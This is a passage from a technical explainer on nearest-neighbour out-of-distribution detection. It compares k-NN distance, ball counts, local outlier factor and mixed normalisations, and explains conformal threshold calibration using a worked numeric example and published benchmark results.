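If TV is 0.3, at least 65% of the OOD inputs pass, whichever distance or neighbourhood the detector uses.

An encoder can lose information by averaging. Many image networks end with a grid of values for each feature, with one value for each part of the image, and the penultimate layer keeps only the mean of each grid. A grid with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same mean as one with four 1s. Two quite different images get the same embedding if their means match for every feature.

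*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of what the averaging discards. One version caps the largest value in each grid, sums the results over all features and multiplies an existing OOD score by the total. In the example, the largest values are 4 and 1, so the two images are distinguishable again. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this version reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 35.50% to 16.59%. Hassan and colleagues also report a gain for k-NN.

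Gains were much smaller in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, probably because the network's features for the two datasets are so similar. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that embeddings of dogs can fall among those of cats, and with the bounding-box results, in which earlier layers helped only with far images on CIFAR-100. For near images, the network may never have learned the information that would separate the new classes, in which case the remedy is a different encoder.

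### What the results imply for ball counts

None of these comparisons includes a ball count, but their FPR95 figures, unlike their AUROC figures, also apply to a ball count with matched settings. On Sun and colleagues' contrastive CIFAR-10 embeddings, a ball count with the k-NN threshold as its radius and a minimum of 50 points would have the same average FPR95 of 11.07%.

The closest thing to a test of Gaussian weights is Sun and colleagues' comparison of k-NN with a one-class support vector machine, which scores an input by a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on training points. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 embeddings, the support vector machine had an average FPR95 of 52.27% and an AUROC of 65.16%, far worse than k-NN's 11.07% and 97.93%.

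The kernel's width makes this result hard to interpret. A training point at distance d contributed in proportion to e^(−d²/512). If the embeddings had unit length, as they did for k-NN, no distance was greater than 2 and every kernel value lay between 0.992 and 1. The sum would then depend almost entirely on the input's distance from a weighted average of the training points, and hardly at all on how many are nearby. A kernel density estimate with a much narrower kernel could perform quite differently on the same embeddings.

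### Search cost and missed neighbours

The simplest way to find the nearest neighbours is to compute the distance to every stored embedding. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, this brought the total time per image to 10.31 milliseconds, compared with 7.04 for softmax confidence. With only 1% of the training images stored, the extra time disappeared. Yang and colleagues instead compute all the cosine similarities in one matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, which works because scaled embeddings have the same order under cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Their detector took 10 seconds to score the ImageNet-200 test images from their features, compared with 30 for k-NN with a standard search library, although part of the difference may come from storing half as many training embeddings.

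Larger collections may need an approximate search, which examines only some of the stored embeddings. One common kind divides the embeddings into cells and searches only the cells closest to the input, so it can miss a true neighbour just across a cell's border.

A missed neighbour can only make the input look less familiar. The search chooses from a subset of the training points, so the k-th smallest distance it finds is at least r_k(x), and it finds at most N_r(x) points within r. In the running example, the query at 15.05 has six training points within 0.25. If the search misses two of them, the count falls to four and the distance to the fifth neighbour rises from 0.25 to 0.35, so with k = 5 and r = 0.25, both rules flag a familiar input. With a fixed threshold, missed neighbours can add false alarms but cannot make the detector accept an OOD input that an exact search would flag.

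This holds only if the distances to the points the search finds are exact. Some search programs compress the stored embeddings to save memory, and a compressed embedding can appear closer than it is. If the operator sets the threshold using ID images that went through the same approximate search, it will be somewhat higher than with an exact search. The higher threshold restores the intended false-alarm rate, but the detector may then accept an OOD input whose neighbours the search happens to find.

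Using an approximate search can have little effect on the distance when k is large. If a search misses a random tenth of the training points, the 1,000th point it finds is roughly the 1,111th nearest. With an intrinsic dimension of 20, that point is only about 0.5% farther away than the true 1,000th neighbour. However, real searches do not miss points at random, and Sun and colleagues used an exact search, so their results do not show how much accuracy an approximate one would lose.

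## How one setting treats dense and sparse regions

Training data are rarely spread evenly. A collection of road scenes might contain thousands of clear days and a few dozen snowstorms, and the embeddings of the snowstorms would probably lie farther apart. A single threshold on the ball count or the k-NN distance sets the same minimum density for both. It can therefore flag valid inputs in sparse regions and accept OOD inputs just outside dense ones.

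### One density cut-off everywhere

A detector that requires r_k(x) ≤ r and one that requires N_r(x) ≥ k both accept an input when its estimated density is at least k/(n V_d r^d). With k = 5 and r = 0.25 in the running example, this limit is 0.01, which is the density of group B and one ninetieth of the density of group A. An input can therefore lie well outside A and still be accepted, up to 0.246 past A's last point, which is 221 times the gap between neighbours in A.

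The query at 1.2 lies 180 such gaps outside A, and the query at 15.05 lies inside B, yet 1.2 looks more familiar on both scores. It has 46 training points within 0.25, while 15.05 has six, and its r_5 is 0.204, while that of 15.05 is 0.25. With these settings of r and k, no threshold on either score can flag 1.2 and accept 15.05.

With k = 1, a distance threshold of 0.1 separates this pair, but the problem recurs for inputs closer to A. An input at 1.04 is still 36 gaps outside A, but its nearest training point is only 0.04 away. Flagging it with k = 1 requires a threshold below 0.04, which also flags at least a fifth of group B. With k = 2, any threshold that flags the input at 1.04 also flags all of B.

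In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) gave a general argument of this kind about Knorr and Ng's outliers, which are defined by a fixed radius and a minimum count. The paper's example has a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the dense one. Suppose every sparse point is farther from its nearest neighbour than the stray point is from the dense cluster. If the radius is too short to reach from the stray point to the dense cluster, the stray point has no neighbours, but neither does any sparse point. If the radius is longer, the stray point has neighbours in the dense cluster, and any minimum count high enough to flag it also flags many of the sparse points.

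### Where the false alarms fall

The overall false-alarm rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the ID inputs. If an operator accepts a 5% rate overall and all the false alarms fall in a group with 10% of the ID inputs, the rate within that group is 0.05/0.10 = 50%. A group with 5% or less of the ID inputs could have every input flagged without the overall rate exceeding 5%.

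A cut-off of 0.225 on r_5 produces almost exactly this result in the running example. Inside A, r_5 never exceeds 0.0045. In most of B it is between 0.2 and 0.25, so the detector flags about half of B and none of A. It still accepts the query at 1.2.

The overall false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of inputs. If B's share rose from 10% to 40% after the operator set this cut-off, it would rise from about 5% to about 20%, even though inputs within each group looked the same as before.

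AUROC can hide the imbalance. If every OOD input were at 1.2, r_5 would have an AUROC of about 0.91, because it ranks all of A correctly and A supplies 90% of the ID inputs. But it would rank about nine in ten inputs from B as more unfamiliar than the OOD inputs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, follow the usual practice of choosing one threshold that accepts 95% of ID validation data. When an input scores well beyond the threshold during use, their detector stores it and multiplies later distances to it by a constant, so that inputs near it are scored as more unfamiliar. This helps when the stored input is OOD. But the detector could also store a valid input from a sparse group, and that false alarm could then lead to more for similar inputs.

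A separate threshold for each group would even out the rates, but it requires knowing which group an input belongs to. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead give each stored point its own radius.

### Why an expanding neighbourhood does not help

The k-NN search handles uneven density by expanding the neighbourhood where data are sparse. It finds five neighbours for the query at 15.05 just as it does for the query at 0.5, which helps when the neighbours vote on a label.

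An OOD detector, however, compares the radius of the expanded neighbourhood, r_k(x), with a fixed cut-off r. Since r_k(x) ≤ r exactly when N_r(x) ≥ k, this is equivalent to checking whether a ball of fixed radius r contains at least k points. For the detector to adapt to local density, the cut-off would have to vary.

The number line exaggerates how much room a threshold loose enough for the sparse group leaves around the dense one. In one dimension, a group that is one ninetieth as dense has neighbour distances 90 times as long, but in 20 dimensions they are only about 25% longer, since 90^(1/20) is about 1.25. With a threshold that much looser, an OOD input displaced from the dense group at right angles to the directions in which the data vary would pass only if the displacement were less than about three quarters of that group's usual neighbour distance.

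The unequal false alarms do not shrink in the same way. With k = 50 and constant density in 20 dimensions, random variation typically changes the k-NN distance by less than 1%. A group whose distances are 25% longer would still have nearly all of the largest distances, and so nearly all of the false alarms.

### Dividing by the neighbours' own distances

Local normalisation judges an input's k-NN distance against the spacing of the training points around it. A simple version is

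s(x) = r_k(x) / (mean of r_k(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x),

where r_k(o) is the distance from the training point o to its k-th nearest other training point. A score near 1 means that the input is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs.

For the query at 1.2, the five nearest neighbours are the last five points of A. The outermost one has all its neighbours on one side, so its r_5 is five gaps long. The next has an r_5 of four gaps, and the other three have an r_5 of three gaps. The mean is 3.6 gaps, or 0.004, so the score is 0.204/0.004, or about 51.

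For the query at 15.05, every neighbour again has an r_5 of three gaps, but the gap here is 0.1, so the score is 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. A query midway between two training points deep inside A also scores 0.83, because the 90-fold difference in spacing cancels in the ratio. The query at 1.04, which the global threshold misclassified, scores 11.

### The local outlier factor

Breunig and colleagues proposed a more elaborate ratio, the local outlier factor (LOF), in the same paper. It replaces the ordinary distance from x to a training point o with the reachability distance,

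reach_k(x, o) = max( r_k(o), d(x, o) ).

The reachability distance from x to o is the distance between them, unless x is closer to o than o's k-th neighbour is. In that case it is r_k(o), the distance from o to that neighbour. All inputs this close to o are therefore treated as equally far from it, which reduces chance variation in the score.

The local reachability density of x, written lrd(x), is 1 divided by the mean reachability distance from x to its neighbours. LOF compares this density with that of the neighbours:

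LOF(x) = (mean of lrd(o) over the neighbours o of x) / lrd(x).

Breunig and colleagues used LOF to rank the points in a data set. An OOD detector can apply it to a new input by finding the input's neighbours among the training points and keeping the training points' densities fixed.

For the input at 1.2, the neighbours are 180 to 184 gaps away, so the mean reachability distance is 182 gaps. The neighbours' own mean reachability distances are between 3.2 and 3.8 gaps, so the LOF is about 52. The table also includes two inputs beyond the far end of B.

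| Query | r_5 | Neighbours' mean r_5 | Simple ratio | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0033 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 15.05 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.204 | 0.004 | 51 | 52 |
| 5 | 4.004 | 0.004 | 1,001 | 1,023 |
| 20.1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 5.5 | 0.36 | 15 | 15 |

The input 0.5 coincides with a training point and 15.05 lies midway between two, but the reachability distance removes this difference, so both have a LOF of exactly 1.

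Breunig and colleagues prove that a point deep inside a cluster has a LOF close to 1 if the reachability distances within the cluster are similar. They also bound the LOF of any point using the reachability distances from the point to its neighbours (the first set) and from those neighbours to their own neighbours (the second set). The LOF is at least the smallest distance in the first set divided by the largest in the second, and at most the largest in the first divided by the smallest in the second. At 1.2, the first set runs from 180 to 184 gaps and the second from 3 to 5, so the LOF is between 36 and about 61.

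One test of LOF used simulated data containing a few outliers, a sparse bell-shaped cluster and three denser clusters, two of which were uniform. Every point in the two uniform clusters had a LOF of 1, although the clusters differed in density, and seven outliers had clearly higher values. On statistics for ice-hockey players, LOF gave its highest score to the same player whom Knorr and Ng had found with a fixed distance, so the two approaches can agree on real data.

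Local normalisation can also change which training points count as nearest. LOF finds the neighbours by ordinary distance and then corrects for density. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025), on detecting unusual sounds under changed recording conditions, corrects each distance for density first and then picks the smallest.

This reversal can have odd effects when densities differ greatly. Suppose a detector divides the distance to each training point by that point's own r_5. For the query at 1.2, the last point of A gets 0.2/0.0056 ≈ 36 and the first point of B gets 8.8/0.5 = 17.6. The corrected nearest neighbour is in B, 8.8 units away. The query still looks unfamiliar, but less so than if it were compared with A. In the sound tests, the method performed slightly better than existing normalisations, and it does not require information about the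 recording conditions.

### Mixing local and global spacing

Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, use a more cautious correction as one part of a detector for time series, such as readings from a set of sensors. LEAP cuts a recording into windows and embeds them with a neural network. It stores up to 1,200 embeddings from a stretch of normal data and measures the distance d(x) from a new window to the nearest stored one. It then computes

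d(x) / ( α · local spacing + (1 − α) · global spacing ).

The local spacing is the average nearest-neighbour distance of the k stored embeddings closest to x. The global spacing is the median nearest-neighbour distance over the whole store. Both exclude each embedding's distance to itself. With α = 0, the correction does not affect the ranking, and with α = 1 it is purely local. Moya-Mota and colleagues use α = 0.25 and k = 4.

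In the running example, the global spacing is 0.0011, because most training points are in A. The denominator is 0.0011 near A and 0.026 near B, so an input near B can be about 23 times as far from the training points as an input near A and get the same score, instead of 90 times. The query at 15.05 scores 1.9, the highest score of any input within the spans of A and B, and the query at 1.04 scores 36. The global part also raises the score of the query at 25 to 197, from the 51 that a purely local correction would give, but leaves the query at 1.2 at 180. The mixed score therefore ranks the query at 25, which is 5.1 from the nearest training point, above the query at 1.2, which is 0.2 away.

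Moya-Mota and colleagues tested the correction on 180 multivariate time series. They measured VUS-PR, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, averaged over thresholds and over tolerances for slightly early or late alarms. A higher score is better. The correction raised VUS-PR from 0.4954 to 0.5034. It improved results on 84 series, worsened them on 42 and left 54 unchanged. The gain was at least 0.01 on only 35 series. Adding the uncorrected distance to the detector had raised VUS-PR by 0.0343, more than four times as much. These figures come from a single run.

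In an earlier test on 20 series, a purely local correction had the best average, 0.7101, compared with 0.6717 for α = 0.25. But the gain came mainly from two series, the median gain was zero, and nine series did worse. Moya-Mota and colleagues kept the smaller α because local spacing can come close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable.

### Where local normalisation fails

Duplicates are the extreme case of near-zero spacing. Suppose the training set contains six copies of the point at 15.0. Each copy has five others at distance 0, so its r_5 is 0. The nearest neighbours of a valid input at 15.04 are all copies, so both the simple ratio and LOF become infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume there are no duplicates, and suggest counting only neighbours at different positions if there are. That would not help with near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video, whose spacing is tiny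 but not zero.

LEAP's global spacing keeps the score finite, but not necessarily low. The input at 15.04 would score 48, whereas without the duplicates the highest score for a valid input was 1.9.

Very small groups cause a different failure. If a group has k or fewer points, the neighbourhoods of its members must include points from outside the group. Suppose the training set also has a valid third group of three points, at 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2. A new input at 30.05 belongs to this group, while one at 25 is OOD.

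| Input | Should count as | r_5 | Simple ratio | LOF | LEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.05 | Familiar | 10.25 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| 25 | Unfamiliar | 5.2 | 0.81 | 9.5 | 194 |

All three scores based on five neighbours rank the OOD input as the more familiar one. The three points of the small group have an r_5 above 10 because their neighbourhoods reach into B. The simple ratio treats these long distances as normal spacing, so its value at 25 falls from 15 to 0.81. LEAP gets the order right because it uses only nearest-neighbour distances, and each member of the small group has another member 0.1 away.

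*Mind the Gap* (2026) finds what it calls cluster exits in embeddings of machine sounds. When a recording's neighbours are sorted by distance, a cluster exit is the point where they start to fall outside the recording's cluster and the distance jumps. The jump comes after fewer neighbours in the target domain, to which the detector has to generalise, than in the source domain. A neighbourhood size that suits the source domain can therefore be too large for the target domain.

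Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10 to limit chance variation. They also point out that k sets the minimum size a group must have for other points to be judged outliers relative to it. In one example with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the points in the smallest group look like strong outliers when k is between 10 and 35. At k = 36, neighbourhoods in the middle group start to include points from the smallest, and from k = 45 the middle group's points also look like outliers. Whether 35 points should count as a legitimate group or a set of outliers depends on the application. To avoid relying on one k, Breunig and colleagues compute LOF over a range of values and take the highest score.

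In a sparse region, local normalisation can also make an OOD input look normal. If an operator sets the threshold on the simple ratio at 2, to allow for the uneven spacing of real data, the detector accepts inputs up to 0.0036 beyond the end of A and up to 0.32 beyond the end of B. The query at 20.1, which is 0.2 outside B, passes with a ratio of 1.7. A plain threshold of 0.25 on r_5 would have flagged it, because its r_5 is 0.6.

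This extra room is appropriate if B is a valid group whose range the training data do not quite cover, but harmful if inputs just outside B need different treatment or if the points of B are recording errors. Even when B is valid, the model has had only 100 training examples there and may make more mistakes. An operator might then prefer a detector that is more cautious in B, despite the higher false-alarm rate.

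### Comparisons of global and local scores

Large comparisons of these methods mostly use tabular data, and they score points in a data set that already contains anomalies. *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Campos, Zimek and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 nearest-neighbour methods on 11 base data sets. According to a summary in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023), LOF significantly outperformed several of the others.

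Other comparisons in that summary found that the best method depends on the type of anomaly. Global anomalies lie where data are sparse overall, while local anomalies lie where data are sparse compared with nearby regions. Goldstein and Uchida tested 19 algorithms on 10 data sets in 2016 and recommended k-NN distance for global anomalies and LOF for local ones. Steinbuss and Böhm reached a similar conclusion in 2021 using artificial anomalies they added to real data.

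*ADBench* (2022) covers 30 algorithms and 57 data sets, including some adapted from images and text. Bouman and colleagues report that it found no significant differences among the 14 algorithms that use no labels.

Bouman and colleagues ran 32 algorithms on 52 data sets. They averaged each algorithm's AUROC over a range of settings rather than tuning them, because tuning would require labelled anomalies. For the neighbour methods, k ranged from 5 to 30. They dropped three data sets on which nearly every algorithm performed close to chance, and grouped the rest by which algorithms did well on them. This gave 12 data sets that they call local and 37 that they call global.

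| Score | All data sets | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.785 |
| Mean distance to k neighbours | 0.766 | 0.740 | 0.774 |
| LOF | 0.630 | 0.71 | 0.603 |
| Highest LOF over the range of k | 0.661 | 0.71 | 0.643 |

LOF has a lower average than either distance score even on the local data sets, even though the grouping favours LOF. A data set counted as local largely because LOF and similar methods did well on it. The group does include one data set that its creators had designed to contain local anomalies, which suggests that the grouping also reflects a real property of the data. On the global data sets, the distance scores lead by more than 0.17. Taking the highest LOF over a range of k, as Breunig and colleagues advise, narrows this gap by less than a quarter.

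These results may overstate LOF's weakness as an OOD detector. In some of the data sets, more than 30% of the points are anomalies. Several anomalies close together can be one another's neighbours, and LOF then compares each with points of about the same density. Bouman and colleagues think that Campos and colleagues found LOF more successful because they used few data sets, with a low share of anomalies. An OOD detector normally compares inputs with training data that contain few or no anomalies. However, Bouman and colleagues removed all duplicates first, which avoided one of LOF's known problems.

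Ouyang, Echizen and Seo (2023), in *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance*, ran a small test closer to ordinary OOD detection. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on handwritten digits and used its compressed features as embeddings. The kernel score is the average Gaussian weight over all training points. The table gives AUROC.

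| OOD images | Mean k-NN distance | Gaussian kernel | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.933 |

Both global scores did better than LOF, although Ouyang and colleagues used a simplified LOF with ordinary distances in place of reachability distances. The test was also unlikely to show much benefit from a local score, because noise and photographs look nothing like digits and the ten digits have similar numbers of training images. A local score should be most useful when most false alarms come from a rare but valid group, and a single AUROC for the whole data set does not show whether the score reduced those false alarms.

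## How to choose the radius, the count and the threshold

A ball count and a k-NN distance both accept an input when at least k training points lie within distance r, so the operator has to set both k and r. Raising r with k fixed flags fewer inputs, because any input accepted at one radius is also accepted at a larger one, while raising k with r fixed flags more. In the running example, if r is raised from 0.25 to 4.1 with k = 5, the detector accepts even the query at 5. If k is raised from 5 to 7 with r = 0.25, it flags all of group B.

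### Changing k and then resetting the threshold

An operator who changes k usually also resets r so that the same share of ID inputs passes. The overall false-alarm rate then stays the same, and only the set of flagged inputs changes.

For a 5% false-alarm rate in the running example, r has to be about 0.025 with k = 1 and about 0.225 with k = 5. Both settings flag roughly half of group B and none of group A, but only k = 1 flags the query at 1.2. The query's nearest training point is 0.2 away, which is outside the k = 1 radius, while its fifth-nearest is 0.204 away, which is inside the k = 5 radius. The larger k needs a much longer radius in the sparse group, but just outside a dense group the fifth neighbour is hardly farther away than the first.

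In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tried three values of k on radar images. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy added noise, applied Sun and colleagues' detector, and reset the threshold for each k to give a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the percentage of images flagged, averaged over the four networks they examined in detail.

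| Test images | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Simulated, without noise | 74.3 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Real radar images | 27.1 | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 88.4 | 89.5 | 75.2 |
| Photographs of objects | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The values in the first row barely change. On all four networks, k = 100 flagged fewer real radar images than k = 1, although Rainey and colleagues do not consider the differences between values of k significant.

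In the same experiment, the networks correctly classified between 91% and 99% of the noise-free simulated images, yet the detector flagged about three quarters of them. A threshold calibrated to give the intended false-alarm rate may still flag many inputs that the model classifies correctly.

### Calibration on held-out data

To calibrate a threshold, an operator scores a set of ID examples and sets the threshold to accept the intended share of them. By default, the Python library DataEval scores each example by its mean cosine distance to 10 neighbours and sets the threshold to accept 95% of the reference data. A higher percentage makes the threshold more permissive.

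Training examples are a poor choice for setting the threshold. Each counts as its own nearest neighbour, which Bahri and colleagues correct by leaving the example out. But the network has also been fitted to these examples, so their embeddings may lie closer together than those of new ID inputs. If so, a threshold based on them would cause more false alarms than intended. Rainey and colleagues set their threshold using distances within the reference set, and their false-alarm rates of 1.0% to 1.7% were mostly slightly above the target, though their test images also came from a slightly different radar angle.

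Held-out ID examples avoid both problems. Let m be the number of calibration examples, none of which the network or the detector has used before. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, convert a new input's score into

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (m + 1),

where a more extreme score is a longer k-NN distance or a lower ball count. The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the intended false-alarm rate.

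Suppose m = 999 and 19 calibration inputs have a k-NN distance at least as long as the new input's. Then p = 20/1,000 = 0.02, and a detector with α = 0.05 flags the input. Using this detector is the same as setting the distance threshold at the 950th smallest calibration distance.

If the new input is ID, its score and the m calibration scores come from the same distribution, so if there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(m + 1), 2/(m + 1) and so on up to 1, and the probability that it is at most α cannot exceed α. The added 1 in the numerator of the p-value formula counts the new input itself.

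With m calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a detector needs at least 19 examples to flag anything at α = 0.05, and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

Ties make the p-value larger, and ball counts often tie. With r = 0.04 in the running example, 2% of ID inputs have an empty ball and 8% have exactly one training point in it. With a large calibration set, the p-value is about 0.02 for an empty ball and 0.10 for a ball with one point. At α = 0.05 the detector flags only the empty balls, so its false-alarm rate is 2%. Adding a small random number to each score would break the ties and raise the rate to 5%, but the detector would then flag a random three eighths of the inputs with one point in the ball.

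### An average over calibration sets

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new inputs. An operator has only one calibration set, and the false-alarm rate with that set may be above or below α. Bates and colleagues use a result of Vovk to show that, for scores without ties, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(m + 1) rounded down. For α = 0.05, the rate's standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with m = 99 and 0.7 with m = 999.

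Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographed house numbers. They split more than 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured each set's false-alarm rate on the remaining images, with α = 0.1. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution, whose standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. Novello and colleagues point out that published AUROC and FPR figures vary with the test sample for the same reason, and they propose versions that include a margin for this variation.

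An individual operator can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using larger p-values. Bates and colleagues enlarge them so that, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most α for every α at once. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.038. For a single α, a smaller correction is enough. By the Beta formula with m = 999, flagging only when p ≤ 0.041 keeps the rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Both corrections also let more OOD inputs through.

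When OOD inputs are rare, an operator may care more about the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share for a batch of N inputs. It finds the largest j for which at least j inputs have p ≤ jq/N, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms, and flags those inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the procedure keeps the average share at or below q, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Flagging 100 of 10,000 inputs at q = 0.1 requires their p-values to be at most 0.001, which takes at least 999 calibration examples.

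The number of extra detections gained by allowing more false alarms varies by detector. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a classifier for the spectra of supernovae and other short-lived objects in the sky. Its anomaly detector combines k-NN distance with 15 other scores. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 238 of 289 rare spectra. Flagging every spectrum that any of three separately trained versions flagged raised this to 244 but roughly tripled the false alarms.

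All these results assume that the calibration inputs and new ID inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. A new camera or a change in lighting can break this assumption. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) examines p-values from as few as four calibration scores. With four scores, a p-value can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With Gaussian noise added to MVTec, a dataset of photographs of manufactured products, 34.1% of normal images had a p-value of 0.2, more than the 20% maximum for valid p-values.

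### Separate thresholds for groups

Conformal calibration controls only the overall false-alarm rate. With α = 0.05 in the running example, it would give the cut-off of 0.225 on r_5, which puts all the false alarms in group B.

No rule can guarantee a low false-alarm rate at every ID input without assumptions about the data. For any OOD input, there could be a second training distribution that puts one millionth of its probability in a tiny region around that input and is otherwise the same as the true one. With 1,999 training and calibration examples, the two distributions almost always produce samples that look alike. The input is ID under the second distribution, so a rule that guarantees at most 5% false alarms everywhere can flag it at most 5% of the time. The rule can therefore flag it at most about 5.2% of the time under the true distribution, which makes the rule useless as a detector.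 *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes the same obstacle for prediction intervals, where a guarantee at every point requires an infinite expected length. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), researchers have since pursued relaxed versions of the guarantee.

One such relaxation divides the inputs into a finite number of groups and guarantees the rate in each. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this Mondrian conformal prediction. The detector compares a new input only with the calibration examples in the same group, so each group has its own threshold. ASTRANet calibrates its anomaly score this way.

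The rule that assigns inputs to groups must work without knowing whether an input is OOD. In the running example, it could assign each input to the group of its nearest training point. With α = 0.02 and k = 5, the threshold on r_5 would be about 0.0028 for group A and 0.30 for group B. The detector would then flag the query at 1.2 and accept the one at 15.05, which no single threshold on r_5 can do.

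Separate thresholds need far more calibration data. Each group needs at least 19 examples for α = 0.05, and the spread of its Beta distribution depends on how many examples it has. To keep the standard deviation at 0.7 percentage points within group B, the operator needs 999 calibration examples from B, or about 10,000 ID examples overall if they arrive in their natural proportions. A group with 1% of the inputs would require about 100,000. Merging small groups reduces the number of examples needed, but the guarantee then holds only for the merged group as a whole.

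### Outliers in the calibration set

OOD examples in the calibration set usually have long distances and push the threshold up. If 10 of 999 calibration examples are OOD and score higher than all the others, the false-alarm rate at α = 0.05 falls to about 4%. At α = 0.01, the detector flags only inputs that score higher than at least one of the ten, so it raises hardly any false alarms but may miss most OOD inputs.

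Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that such contamination keeps the false-alarm rate below α as long as the outliers tend to score higher than ID examples. They tested several remedies on six image collections, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The table gives the false-alarm rate for α = 1%, averaged over the six collections.

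| Outliers in the calibration set | No treatment | Highest scores deleted | 50 highest scores checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Deleting the highest scores without looking at them also removes unusual ID examples, which makes the threshold too strict. Having a person check the 50 highest-scoring examples and remove only the real outliers worked much better. At 5% contamination, this raised the number of detections by 79%, compared with 96% for a clean calibration set. Calibrating on a small clean set, built by checking 50 randomly chosen examples instead, produced no detections, because the smallest possible p-value with at most 50 examples is about 2%.

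### When the training set grows

A threshold is valid only for the training set it was calibrated with. Solving the k-NN density formula for the distance gives, for an ID input x in a region of roughly constant density,

r_k(x) ≈ (k / (n V_d f(x)))^(1/d).

With k fixed, doubling the number of reference points n multiplies the distance to the kth nearest neighbour by 2^(−1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. The distance shrinks by about 29% in two dimensions and 7% in ten. With the radius fixed, doubling n doubles the expected count in the ball, whatever the dimension.

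If n doubles and the operator keeps the old r and k, the lowest density that the detector accepts falls by half. The detector then raises fewer false alarms but also accepts more OOD inputs near the edge of the data. Doubling k along with n would keep the k-NN distances of ID inputs about the same, but retraining the network on the larger set also changes the embeddings, so the operator still has to recalibrate.

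Outside the data, by contrast, the k-NN distance cannot fall below the distance to the edge of the data. If group A had 1,800 evenly spaced points instead of 900, the distance from the query at 1.2 to its fifth neighbour would fall only from 0.204 to 0.202, while the query's count within 0.25 would rise from 46 to 91. More training data therefore make it easier to separate OOD inputs from ID ones, provided the operator tightens the threshold to match.

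### A radius that catches every OOD input

Calibration on ID data controls false alarms and gives no information about misses. Bahri and colleagues' theorem instead gives a radius at which, with high probability, the detector misses nothing. They assume independent training examples from a bounded region, and a density that satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖^β

for some constant C and some β between 0 and 1. An OOD input is one where the density is zero. This rules out the running example, where the density drops abruptly at the ends of the groups.

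Around an OOD input, the density is at most C r^β anywhere within distance r. The expected number of training points in the ball is therefore at most n V_d r^d · C r^β. Bahri and colleagues choose the radius that makes this bound equal to k/2:

r = (k / (2C n V_d))^(1/(β+d)).

An OOD input passes only if its ball holds at least k points, where k is twice the maximum expected number. The theorem requires k to be large enough that probably no OOD input has such an excess.

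The ID inputs that the detector flags all have a density of at most

λ = 5 C^(d/(β+d)) · (k / (n V_d))^(β/(β+d)).

To turn this into a false-alarm rate, Bahri and colleagues also assume that the probability that an ID input has a density of at most t is no more than C′t^η, where η is between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is then at most C′λ^η. Their paper prints the bound without the exponent, which is correct for η = 1.

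The bound falls to zero as k/n does, but slowly in high dimensions. With β = η = 1 and k fixed, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 2,048 times as much in ten. The theorem is evidence that a suitable radius r exists, but an operator cannot compute r from it because C and β are unknown.

### Planted and mislabelled training points

Training sets can contain OOD examples, by mistake or because someone planted them. In the running example, with k = 1 and r = 0.25, one stray training point at 5.1 would make a detector accept every input from 4.85 to 5.35.

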